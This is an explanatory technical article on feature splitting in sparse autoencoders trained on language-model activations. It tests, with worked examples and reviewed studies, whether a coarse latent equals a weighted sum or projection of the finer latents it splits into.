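# Whether a coarse feature equals a projection or weighted sum of the finer features it splits into

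## Sparse autoencoders and how broad features split

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts people can interpret. Each part is a direction in the space of the model's activations, and the set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. Researchers choose the dictionary's size, which affects what its entries mean. Where a small dictionary has one broad entry, a larger dictionary for the same activations often has several narrower ones and no broad one. Researchers call this feature splitting. Whether anyone can recover the broad entry from the narrow ones depends on how an SAE works and why the splitting happens.

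### Activations as sums of directions

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of a word) into a list of numbers, and each layer computes new lists from the earlier ones. Each list is called an activation vector. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point. The individual numbers are poor units for interpretation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron of a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

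Work on SAEs starts from a different unit, the direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) motivates this view with word-vector arithmetic, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives roughly "queen". The hypothesis requires only the representation to be linear. Deciding whether a text is sarcastic may take a great deal of nonlinear computation, but the model then represents the result by adding a vector.

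A model can store more concepts than its space has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n, and a model can use those to store concepts. Reading along one direction then also picks up a little of every other direction that overlaps with it, which is called interference.

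*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three unit-length directions, each representing one concept, lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so any two have an inner product of −1/2. If only the first concept is present, with strength t, then projecting onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into t, 0 and 0, the correct strengths. But if all three concepts are present with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, which is the same result as when no concept is present. So the scheme works when concepts are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

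Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions when the features are sparse. They trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were dense, a network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They left open how far these results apply to large models.

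### What the autoencoder computes

If a model does store sparse concepts in superposition, one can try to recover them by looking for a large set of directions of which only a few are needed to rebuild any given activation vector. An SAE does this in two steps. Each entry of its dictionary, or latent, first gets an activation from the encoder:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU( wᵢ · (x − b) + aᵢ )

Here x is the model's activation vector, wᵢ is the weight vector that detects latent i, and aᵢ and b are learned offsets. Because of the ReLU, fᵢ(x) is never negative, and for most latents on most inputs it is zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

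x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, and fᵢ(x)dᵢ is its contribution to the reconstruction of x. Apart from the constant b, the reconstruction is nothing but the sum of these contributions. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average over many activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total activation, with the constant λ setting its strength. Decoder directions have length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the decoder vectors huge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector. Later designs control sparsity in other ways. For example,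 a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest activations on each input and sets the others to zero. In all these designs, the reconstruction is a sum of contributions from the features.

The vector that detects a latent (its encoder direction) can differ from the vector the latent writes (its decoder direction). In a replication that accompanies the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between the two, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two latents can therefore write nearly the same direction but fire on different inputs, so a relation between the decoder directions of two dictionaries does not determine how their activations are related.

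The equations don't fix the number of latents, so the same layer can be described with different numbers of them. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on one layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance.

### One base64 latent becomes three

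The example that made splitting well known comes from Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents. The dictionary of 512 has one latent for base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. That latent appears to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary of 4,096 has three base64 latents, and the dictionary of 16,384 has many more.

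Two of the three latents are easy to describe. One fires mostly on letters within base64 and the other mostly on digits. Both raise the probability of largely the same next tokens, but the digit latent raises the probability of further digits much less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this difference to tokenization. Two digits in a row would normally form a single token, so a single-digit token is evidence that no digit comes next.

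The third latent had no obvious rule, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. This clue led the researchers to decode the texts on which it fired most. They found stretches of ordinary ASCII characters, which were absent from the top examples of the other two latents. The model was distinguishing base64 that encodes readable text from base64 that does not, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

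The activations of the three latents "seem to jointly cover" those of the original one, meaning that on tokens where the original latent is active, at least one of the three is active too. This does not establish how strong the activations are, or whether the three values combine to give the original latent's value.

A narrow latent can come from more than one broad latent. Bricken and colleagues linked latents on mathematics and physics across dictionary sizes by the cosine similarity of their activations, computed on the tokens where one of the pair fires. Latents both split and merged from one size to the next, so the links did not form a tree.

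### Why larger dictionaries favour narrower latents

The loss works against a larger dictionary keeping the general base64 latent and adding specialized ones beside it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose every base64 token has the activation vector 4c + 3s, where c is a direction shared by all base64 and s is a direction specific to one of three kinds of base64. All these directions are orthogonal unit vectors.

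A dictionary could hold a latent for c and one for each of the three kinds. Every base64 token would then activate two latents, at strengths 4 and 3, and incur a penalty of 7λ. The dictionary could instead omit the general latent and hold three latents, each pointing along 4c + 3s for its own kind. The vector 4c + 3s has length 5, so a single activation of 5 reconstructs it perfectly, at a penalty of 5λ. The second arrangement has a lower penalty and uses three latents instead of four. It has no latent for base64 in general, although c is part of every vector. A dictionary with room for only one base64 latent has to use a single direction for all three kinds, which leaves some error on each.

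*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) generalizes the argument. Whenever two latents with different directions fire on the same input, one latent aligned with their sum could produce the same output with less total activation, because the sum of two arrows pointing in different directions is shorter than their combined lengths. If adding latents carries no penalty, the loss can therefore reach its minimum with only one active latent per input, and splitting can continue until each ray of data (all the points that lie in one direction from the offset b) has its own latent.

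A related result of Dorrell's still applies when fewer latents are available. If one latent fires only when another does, as a latent for "labrador" would fire only alongside one for "dog", the pair cannot be part of an optimal dictionary unless their directions coincide. Splitting "dog" into latents for separate breeds removes the conflict, since at most one breed is then active at a time. The dictionary can also keep the general latent but with gaps where specific latents fire instead, which is called absorption. Dorrell analyses ideal solutions of the L1 loss, which a real encoder may not reach. But in a trained SAE for the small language model GPT-2, none of 14 million pairs of latents broke the pairwise condition.

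The effect can also occur without an L1 penalty. If the autoencoder instead limits the number of active latents, representing an input with both a general latent and a specific one uses one more of the allowed latents than the specific one alone. The effect also occurs with features other than base64. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general, even though the general category may be what the model uses.

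This makes it unclear whether the narrow latents are distinct features of the model that the small dictionary had lumped together or by-products of the loss. Bricken and colleagues faced this question with the hundreds of latents they found for the word "the", such as "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. If the model stores "the" and "physics" separately, the L1 penalty could be responsible for the fused latents, because a code with one latent per combination is sparser. They thought it likely, though, that the model itself also fuses the two to some extent. Separate directions can only add their effects on the next token, one making words that follow "the" more likely and the other making words common in physics more likely, while a dedicated direction allows a sharper prediction.

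The loss alone can cause splitting, even when the data has no finer features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) constructs an artificial data set from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, with each cloud as one true feature. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents has a lower total loss on this data than the best dictionary of two, for every tested value of λ up to about 7. Other decomposition methods can behave differently. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations, and reports that between 6,500 and 7,000 components are used however many are available. A latent's splitting is therefore weak evidence on its own that the model has the finer concepts. The evidence is better for the base64 latents, because each has a distinct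 pattern that the researchers could check against the text.

### The small dictionary as a summary

To explain why larger dictionaries split the latents of smaller ones, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that dictionary learning would return with unlimited dictionary size. On this view, many of these features form clusters with very similar directions because they have similar effects on the model's output. For example, the features for different kinds of base64 all lead the model to predict more base64. A dictionary with too few latents to represent every feature in a cluster returns a less specific latent that covers roughly the same cases. A small dictionary therefore gives a "summary" of the model's features, and the choice of dictionary size matters less than one might fear.

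The conjecture made sense of some odd latents. The small dictionary contained latents that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a word-initial P. These seemed pointless because the model has simpler ways to react to a single token. Larger dictionaries instead had many latents for P in different contexts, with different effects on the output. The single P latent seemed to be a coarse version of these.

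The idealised set itself is harder to justify. If Dorrell is right about the limit, an unlimited dictionary trained on the L1 loss approaches one latent per ray of data, and it is hard to see why those latents should be the model's own concepts. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the "correct number of features" might not be a well-posed notion. But the idea that a coarse latent summarises finer ones does not need an idealised set, because one can take any small and large dictionary for the same layer and examine how a coarse latent in the small one relates to the split latents in the large one.

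Recent papers describe the relation between a coarse latent and its finer latents in incompatible ways. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) suggests that a larger dictionary may reconstruct a single coarse latent's vector as a linear combination of several finer ones, which would have to be active together. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the coarse latent as approximately the union of finer latents that hardly overlap, so usually only one is active on a given input and there are no others to add to it. The base64 latents look more like a union because they jointly cover the original, but a union specifies only which inputs activate the coarse latent, not how strongly they activate it or what its direction is.

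A coarse latent in a small dictionary has a decoder direction and an activation. The direction might be a weighted sum of the directions of the latents it splits into in a larger dictionary, and the activation might be a weighted sum of their activations. One might also get the activation by projecting the split latents' combined output onto the coarse direction. These are different claims, so some could be true while others are false, and it is possible that none are true.

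## Three versions of the claim and when each holds

### The claims in formulas

Let d₀ be the coarse latent's decoder direction and f₀(x) its activation on an input x. The larger dictionary replaces this latent with K split latents, with decoder directions d₁ to d_K and activations f₁(x) to f_K(x). For the base64 latents, K is 3. All decoder directions have length 1.

Direction claim: d₀ = Σᵢ βᵢ dᵢ

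Sum claim: f₀(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(x) for every x

Projection claim: f₀(x) = d₀ · Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ for every x

The direction claim concerns only the decoder vectors, so one can check it without running the model on any text. The sum claim concerns only activations. Its weights wᵢ must be the same on every input, because weights that could change with the input would fit almost anything. The projection claim uses both. Multiplying it out gives

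f₀(x) = Σᵢ (d₀ · dᵢ) fᵢ(x)

which is the sum claim with its weights fixed in advance: each split latent's weight is the cosine similarity between its direction and the coarse one. So if the projection claim is true, the sum claim is true too. None of the other implications holds.

The sum claim can be true without the projection claim. Suppose f₀ always equals f₁ + f₂, but d₀ has a cosine of only 0.8 with d₁ and with d₂. Weights of 1 recover the activation exactly, while the projection is a fifth too small. The direction claim can be true without either of the others. Suppose d₀ is an exact weighted sum of the split directions, but the coarse latent's encoder has a high threshold, so it outputs zero on weak inputs that still activate a split latent. No fixed weight can map that split latent's positive activations to zero on weak inputs and to the correct positive values on strong ones. The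 worked example below covers the remaining case, where the projection claim is true and the direction claim is false.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove a more general result about pairs of latents. Even when both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, two latents can have identical decoder directions yet never fire together, or orthogonal decoder directions yet exactly proportional activations.

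### The learned latent and the concept's own direction

"The broad feature" can mean the coarse latent that the small dictionary learned, with d₀ and f₀(x) read off from the trained weights. It can also mean the direction v in which the model itself represents the general concept. The strength of the concept on input x is then v · x, and we can state all three claims about v by replacing d₀ with v and f₀(x) with v · x.

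The answers can differ, and so can the judgment of whether a dictionary is correct. Shi and colleagues point out that calling a merged latent an error requires stating what the latent should match. If the model itself merges two correlated concepts, a latent that merges them describes the model correctly, even though it doesn't match a list of the concepts in the data.

### A parent with three children

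Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use a simple model of a concept family, such as fruit with the children apple, banana and pear. The parent direction v has length 1. Each child has an offset rᵢ, also of length 1, at right angles to v and to the other offsets. The children's directions are

uᵢ = v + αrᵢ

where α sets how much a child differs from the parent. Whether real concepts have orthogonal offsets is a separate question. In Zhang and colleagues' model, several children can be active on one input. Here only one is active at a time, which is also the arrangement towards which splitting pushes a dictionary according to Dorrell. An input then has the form x = tuᵢ, where t is the child's strength. The numbers below use K = 3 and α = 1 unless they say otherwise.

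Suppose the large dictionary has one latent for each child and reconstructs x perfectly. Since uᵢ has length √(1 + α²), or 1.414, the decoder direction of length 1 is uᵢ/1.414 and the activation is 1.414t. Each latent contributes tuᵢ either way, but using uᵢ as the direction and t as the activation is simpler. An encoder can obtain t by taking the dot product of x with rᵢ/α, which picks up nothing from the parent or the other children.

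The sum and projection claims hold exactly for v. Because v is at right angles to every offset,

v · x = t(v · v + α v · rᵢ) = t

The strength of the parent concept equals the activation of whichever child is present, so adding the children's activations with weights of 1 recovers it. Projecting the children's summed contribution onto v gives the same number. Both results hold for any α, however much the children differ.

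The direction claim fails for v. Any weighted sum of the children includes some of their offsets, and the only way to remove the offsets is to set every weight to zero. The squared distance between v and a weighted sum is

‖v − Σᵢ βᵢuᵢ‖² = (1 − Σᵢ βᵢ)² + α² Σᵢ βᵢ²

where (1 − Σᵢ βᵢ)² is the error along v and α² Σᵢ βᵢ² is the error along the offsets. For a given total weight, the sum of squares is smallest when all the weights are equal. Minimizing over that common value gives βᵢ = 1/(K + α²), and the remaining squared error is

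α² / (K + α²)

With K = 3 and α = 1, each weight is 1/4 and the squared error is 1/4. The best weighted sum is 0.75v + 0.25(r₁ + r₂ + r₃), and its cosine similarity with v is √(1 − 1/4), or 0.866. This is the missing case from above, in which the projection claim is true but the direction claim is false.

The failure shrinks as the number of children grows, because offsets that point in different directions partly average out. The table gives the highest cosine similarity with v that any weighted sum of the children can reach.

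| Number of children | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.961 | 0.866 | 0.655 |
| 10 | 0.988 | 0.953 | 0.845 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.981 |

The direction claim is nearly true of v when a concept has a hundred equally distinct children, but it may be far off when the concept has three.

### What a one-latent dictionary learns

Suppose a small dictionary has only one latent for the whole family, the three children are equally frequent, and the decoder offset b is zero. For any decoder direction d of length 1, the best activation is d · x, which leaves a squared error of ‖x‖² − (d · x)². Training therefore pushes d toward the direction that maximizes the average of (d · uᵢ)².

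This direction, d, must be a weighted sum of the child directions uᵢ. Any part of d outside their span would add nothing to d · uᵢ for any child, and because d has length 1, it would leave less length for the part inside it. So the direction claim is true of the learned latent whatever the frequencies and offsets are, as long as the latent has nothing else to represent.

With equal frequencies and orthogonal offsets, the weights are equal as well. Let s be the sum of the children. Every child has the same inner product with s, namely K + α², and s is an eigenvector of the matrix (1/K) Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ with eigenvalue (K + α²)/K. Directions in the children's span at right angles to s have the smaller eigenvalue α²/K. The learned direction is therefore s scaled to length 1:

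d₀ = Σᵢ uᵢ / ‖Σᵢ uᵢ‖

In the example, the coarse latent is 0.866v + 0.289(r₁ + r₂ + r₃). The best approximation to v was a multiple of the same sum, so no combination of the children is at a smaller angle to v than the coarse latent. That angle is 30 degrees, a cosine similarity of 0.866.

The coarse latent's activation is d₀ · x, or 1.155t, on each of the three children. This is a fixed multiple of the child's activation and equals the projection of the child's contribution onto d₀, so the sum and projection claims also hold. In this idealised case, all three claims are true of the coarse latent as learned, but the direction claim is false for the concept's own direction.

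Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, observed this kind of mixing in trained autoencoders. They built data from two orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. The parent was present on a quarter of inputs, and the child appeared on a fifth of the parent's inputs and never without it. They trained an SAE with a single latent, which ideally would have learned the parent alone. It learned a mixture in which the child's component was about a quarter the size of the parent's, in both the encoder and the decoder. The eigenvector calculation above, applied to their frequencies, predicts a ratio of 0.24.

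A stronger sparsity penalty did not remove the mixture. The child never appears without the parent, so including some of the child's direction does not make the latent fire more often. Dorrell similarly concludes that in an optimal dictionary, if "labrador" has no latent of its own, the "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction, even when the two directions are orthogonal.

### Telling the two directions apart

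Data on the three children cannot distinguish d₀ from v, because v · x is t and d₀ · x is 1.155t on all of them, so the two projections differ only in scale. A natural way to estimate the fruit direction is to average the model's activation vectors for apple, banana and pear, which gives one third of Σᵢ uᵢ. That average points along d₀, not v. It is a weighted sum of the children by construction, so a researcher who uses it as the concept's direction cannot then test whether that direction is a weighted sum.

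Inputs outside the three children can distinguish v from d₀. A new fruit with its own orthogonal offset r₄ has a projection of 1 onto v, the same as the other fruits, but its projection onto d₀ is 0.866, compared with 1.155 for the fruits in the training data. A text that mentions fruit without naming a kind, so that x = v, has the same two projections as the new fruit.

Intervening on a model may not distinguish a parent direction from a child direction. Zhang and colleagues took families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and estimated parent and child directions in the small language model Pythia-160m. They added these directions to the activations at layer 6 and measured the increase in the model's preference for the parent category. Parent and child directions produced the same median increase, 0.0523, while random directions had almost no effect. They conclude that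 the effect belongs to the family's subspace and that the experiment does not single out a parent direction.

### Offsets that cancel and children of unequal frequency

The direction claim failed for v because the offsets were orthogonal and could not cancel. If the three offsets instead lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other and sum to zero, the mean of the children is exactly v, so the direction claim holds with weights of 1/3.

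The one-latent dictionary also learns v in this case, provided the offset length α is below √2. The average of (d · uᵢ)² is 1 when d = v and α²/2 when d is any direction in the plane of the offsets. With longer offsets, a latent aligned with a single child leaves less total error than one aligned with the parent. Zhang and colleagues mention the same dependence for their model. The mean of their data includes the orthogonal offsets, so a single latent matches the parent only under an additional assumption such as symmetry.

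Unequal frequencies shift the coarse latent towards the most common child. If the offsets are orthogonal again, but the first child makes up 80% of the family's inputs and the other two 10% each, the learned direction is still a weighted sum of the children. The weights are about 14 to 1 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 to 1 for the frequencies. The direction's cosine similarity is 0.996 with the common child and only 0.751 with v. A latent that appears to represent fruit would almost entirely represent apples, though it would also respond to bananas and pears at a little over half the strength.

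| Target direction | Cosine with v | Weighted sum of the children? | Projection of u₁, u₂, u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent v, orthogonal offsets | 1 | No, 0.866 at best | 1, 1, 1 |
| Learned latent, equal frequencies | 0.866 | Yes, equal weights | 1.15, 1.15, 1.15 |
| Learned latent, frequencies of 80%, 10% and 10% | 0.751 | Yes, about 14 : 1 : 1 | 1.41, 0.80, 0.80 |
| Learned latent, offsets that sum to zero | 1 | Yes, equal weights | 1, 1, 1 |

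The sum claim holds in every row, but the weights do not have to be equal. In the 80% case, an apple and a banana of the same strength activate the coarse latent at 1.41 and 0.80, so adding the split latents' activations without weighting them would give the wrong activation for the coarse latent.

### What disturbs the claims in a trained dictionary

The example assumed that the coarse activation is the plain projection d₀ · x and that the split latents rebuild x perfectly. In a real dictionary neither is quite true. The projection of the model's activation vector onto the coarse direction breaks up as follows:

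d₀ · x = Σ_split fᵢ(x)(d₀ · dᵢ) + Σ_other fⱼ(x)(d₀ · dⱼ) + d₀ · b + d₀ · (x − x̂)

The sum over the split latents is the quantity in the projection claim. The rest of d₀ · x comes from all other latents, the decoder's constant offset, and the reconstruction error. The coarse latent's activation is its encoder's output for x, not d₀ · x itself.

The contributions of other latents are the interference described earlier, now between latents. An unrelated latent with a cosine of only 0.1 with d₀ but an activation of 5 adds 0.5 to the projection. The coarse latent's activation on a fruit of strength 1 was 1.155, so one unrelated latent can change the result by more than 40%. Shi and colleagues review a lower bound on such overlaps. The squared cosines of d directions of length 1 in m dimensions sum to at least d(d − m)/m over all ordered pairs. For 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, the typical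 cosine therefore has a magnitude of at least 0.041. If a hundred unrelated latents were active at strength 1, with overlaps of that size and random signs, they would typically change the projection by around 0.4 in total.

Projecting only the split latents' contribution avoids this, but the result then depends on having found all of them. Projecting the full reconstruction removes the need to choose which latents to include, but the test then tells us almost nothing about splitting, because a good reconstruction gives approximately d · x for any direction d, even one unrelated to splitting.

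Encoder thresholds affect the sum and projection claims but not the direction claim. Suppose every latent's encoder subtracts 0.5 before the ReLU. In units where decoder directions have length 1, the coarse latent fires only if 1.155t > 0.5, or t > 0.43, while a split latent fires if 1.414t > 0.5, or t > 0.35. At strengths between 0.35 and 0.43, a split latent is therefore active while the coarse one is inactive.

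An encoder can also learn to subtract other directions. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives an example in which a parent feature and a child feature are both present at strength 1. The projection onto the parent direction is 1, but the parent latent fires at 1 − δ, where δ can be anything from 0 to 1. Reconstruction remains perfect because the child latent's decoder adds back the missing δ.

The constant b can also contain part of a feature. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on two independent features, the latent learned one of them correctly, but the decoder's offset learned the direction of the other, with a magnitude of 0.2, the probability that the feature was present. Two dictionaries of different sizes can therefore divide the same vector differently between their latents and their offsets. In the extreme case where every input contains one of the children at the same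 strength, b can contain their mean, including all of v, so that the latents represent only the differences.

Shrinkage comes from the L1 penalty, which reduces activations even when the directions are right, as Shi and colleagues note. For one active latent, the loss (p − f)² + λf, where p is the projection of x onto the latent's direction, is smallest at f = p − λ/2. The coarse latent's activation in the example becomes 1.155t − 0.5λ. The split latent's activation is also reduced by 0.5λ, but projecting its contribution onto d₀ multiplies that reduction by 0.816, the cosine between the two directions, which gives 1.155t − 0.41λ. The discrepancy is small when λ is small, but no single weight removes it at every strength. Adding a constant to the prediction corrects the discrepancy when the family is present, but makes the prediction non-zero when the family is absent.

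If several children are active at once, v · x still equals the sum of their activations. For two children at strength 1, x = u₁ + u₂ and v · x = 2. But a threshold now causes a new error. With 0.5 subtracted, the coarse latent gives 0.655 on one child and 1.809 on two, whereas adding the single-child values would predict 1.31.

The large dictionary may also stop using the child latents on such inputs. Zhang and colleagues compare the cost of representing k active children with k child latents and with a single parent latent, when each active latent costs λ. The child latents cost λk and leave no error. The parent latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k from the missing offsets. The parent is cheaper when

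λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 1, this is 2 for two active children and 1.5 for three. So a family could appear as child latents on some inputs and as a parent latent on others, and a sum over the child latents would miss the inputs where the parent latent is used. The formula only compares using child latents alone with using a parent latent alone. In trained TopK SAEs on artificial data, the predicted crossover appeared within one step of the allowed number of active latents in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries kept a parent latent together with latents for the offsets.

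### A fair test

A test must first specify its target, because a good result for d₀ is little evidence about v. It must then select the split latents, using text that is not used for scoring. This selection is difficult because a similarity threshold can miss relevant latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) links latents of two dictionaries if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions exceeds a threshold, set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2. The three children in the example each have a cosine of 0.816 with the coarse latent, so they would pass the higher threshold. With α = 2 the cosine falls to 0.683, and the 0.7 threshold would miss all three, although their activations still recover the coarse latent's activation perfectly.

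Comparing activations can miss a split for a different reason. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an ideal split in which the children have the parent's direction and divide its inputs among themselves. The similarity between the parent's activations and one child's is then the square root of that child's share of the parent's squared activation. It is 0.58 for each of three equal children and 0.1 for a child with a 1% share. Each child looks like a mediocre match on its own, even though the children together reproduce the parent without error, so the test has to compare the parent with the whole group.

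Regression is the natural way to test the sum claim. It finds the weights wᵢ that best predict f₀(x) from the split latents' activations on one set of documents, and the error is then measured on another set. Each document should be entirely in one set, since neighbouring tokens resemble each other. The inputs should include many on which the coarse latent is inactive, or the error will not reflect split latents that fire where the coarse latent does not.

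The weights should be non-negative, because if the split latents are kinds of the coarse concept, each should add to it. A fit that depends on subtracting one large number from another probably works only by coincidence.

The projection claim is harder to confirm by accident than the sum claim because its weights are not fitted. They are the cosines d₀ · dᵢ, so in the example the regression should return 0.816 for every child. If the regression predicts well with quite different weights, the result supports the sum claim but not the projection claim. Leaving out a whole kind of input, such as one fruit, when training the small dictionary or estimating the concept's direction helps to distinguish the learned latent from v, for the reason given above.

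The direction claim is the easiest to confirm by accident. In a space of 512 dimensions, any 512 linearly independent directions can be combined to give every vector exactly, including d₀ and v. The best weighted sum of n random directions in m dimensions has an expected squared cosine of n/m with any given target, so 384 random directions in 512 dimensions reach a cosine of about 0.866. The three true children come equally close to v, which is strong evidence because there are only three of them, whereas the same cosine from 384 latents would be no evidence.

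Requiring non-negative weights is usually not enough, because a dictionary with many more directions than dimensions usually has some on every side of the origin, and non-negative sums of those can still produce any vector. The sum must also use only a few latents. Shi and colleagues describe a study of vectors that measure how activations affect a model's next words. These vectors could span the entire space, so the study allowed only sparse non-negative combinations of them.

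Every score therefore needs a comparison with the same number of random latents. Chanin and colleagues use this control to measure how much existing latents change when they add 64 new ones to an SAE. They take the length of each change's projection onto the span of the new latents and subtract the length of its projection onto 64 random directions. For split latents, a stricter control would draw the random latents from the same dictionary and match them to the split latents by how often they fire, because real decoder directions are not spread evenly through the space.

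Zhang and colleagues' results show why controls of this kind matter. The theory predicted a negative correlation, but their preregistered measure gave +0.41, which they traced mainly to the number of children in each family. They then developed a new measure that corrected for family size, and compared real families with groups whose members came from other families. Two of their statistics were stronger for the real families than for any of the 500 random regroupings (p = 0.002), but a third, which had not been their main statistic at that layer, was not significant (p = 0.108).

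Another control uses a dictionary whose decoder directions are frozen at random values while the rest of the SAE is trained. Shi and colleagues report that such SAEs scored 0.87 on a measure of interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. If their split latents predicted a coarse latent's activation as well as those from ordinary SAEs, the result would come from the encoders and the regression, not from the learned decoder directions.

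## What comparisons of small and large dictionaries show

To study splitting in trained dictionaries, researchers first have to decide which latents in the large dictionary correspond to a given latent in the small one. They can compare the inputs on which the latents fire or the directions the latents write, and the two methods do not always give the same matches.

### Matching latents by their activations

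Bricken and colleagues linked latents from different dictionaries by masked cosine similarity. For each pair of latents, they computed the cosine similarity between the two latents' activations, first on only the tokens where one latent fires, then on only the tokens where the other fires, and kept the larger value. They drew a link if this value exceeded about 0.4. They chose this threshold to keep the graph small enough to draw while still showing how varied the splitting was.

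The masking helps with rare split latents, which otherwise look like poor matches for their parent. In Suvorikova and colleagues' ideal split, the parent's and child's activations are proportional on the tokens where the child is active, so the masked similarity is 1 no matter how rare the child is.

But a link can mean very little. Activations are never negative, so latents that fire together have a fairly high cosine whatever their strengths. If one latent has activations of 1 and 2 on two tokens and the other has 2 and 1, the cosine is 0.8, although one rises where the other falls. If all activations are 1 and a coarse latent fires on only 16% of a narrow latent's tokens, the cosine over the narrow latent's tokens is √0.16, or 0.4, which meets the threshold. A latent that fires on a single token would have a masked similarity of 1 with every latent active there. Bricken and colleagues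 left out a group of latents that fire on fewer than one token in a million, which removes many of the worst cases.

Their best-known graph covers mathematics and physics. It links three latents for technical text in the dictionary of 512 to more specific latents in the larger dictionaries. Some of these distinguish "the" from "a", since slightly different noun phrases follow the two articles, and others distinguish subjects. The coarse latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the dictionary of 16,384, a latent for machine learning raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology raises that of "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory raises that of "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The narrow latents therefore differ both in the inputs that activate them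 and in their effects on the model's predictions.

Because the graph is not a tree, some narrow latents are linked to several coarse ones, so a coarse latent may not equal a weighted sum of the narrow latents it splits into. Suppose a narrow latent fires at strength 1 on two tokens, one coarse latent fires only on the first token, and another coarse latent fires only on the second. In the sum for the first coarse latent, the narrow latent would need a positive weight on the first token and a weight of zero on the second. No fixed weights work for either coarse latent unless some other split latent distinguishes the two tokens.

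Masked similarity can also miss relations. Bricken and colleagues found the context-specific versions of the latent for word-initial P by inspecting latents manually, not by cosine similarity. Latents with similar activations can have different effects. Two latents from separately trained models both fire on "pone", part of an abbreviation for a journal name, and their activations have a correlation of 0.98. Both strongly raise the probability of the full stop that comes next, but their effects across the whole vocabulary are negatively correlated.

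### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues matched latents by the cosine of their decoder directions instead. This takes less computation because it needs no text, and it compares what the latents add to the reconstruction. They also checked it against activations in dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2 Small. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variance in activation similarity, so the two measures can agree much more closely in practice than theory requires. This result concerns pairs of latents, so it does not establish how a coarse latent's activation relates to the activations of a whole group of finer latents.

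To compare groups, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, in which they move latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. They used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, each twice the size of the one before, from 768 to 98,304 latents. Each averages between 35 and 44 active latents per token, so the dictionaries differ far more in size than in sparsity.

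A latent in the larger dictionary counts as novel if its highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one is below 0.7, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. The threshold comes from an experiment that added each latent of the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent dictionary on its own. Latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error, while latents above it tended to increase the error because the dictionary then represented the same information twice.

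A simple calculation gives nearly the same threshold. Suppose an activation vector x lies exactly along the new latent's direction, and the small dictionary reconstructs x with a single latent whose direction has a cosine of c with x. The squared error is (1 − c²)‖x‖². Once added, the new latent supplies all of x, so the old latent's contribution becomes the error, and the squared error is c²‖x‖². Adding the new latent therefore helps only if c² is less than 1/2, or c is less than 0.707. If other latents already supply part of what the old latent missed, the initial error is smaller and the threshold is lower. This may partly explain why Leask and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.4 for Gemma 2.

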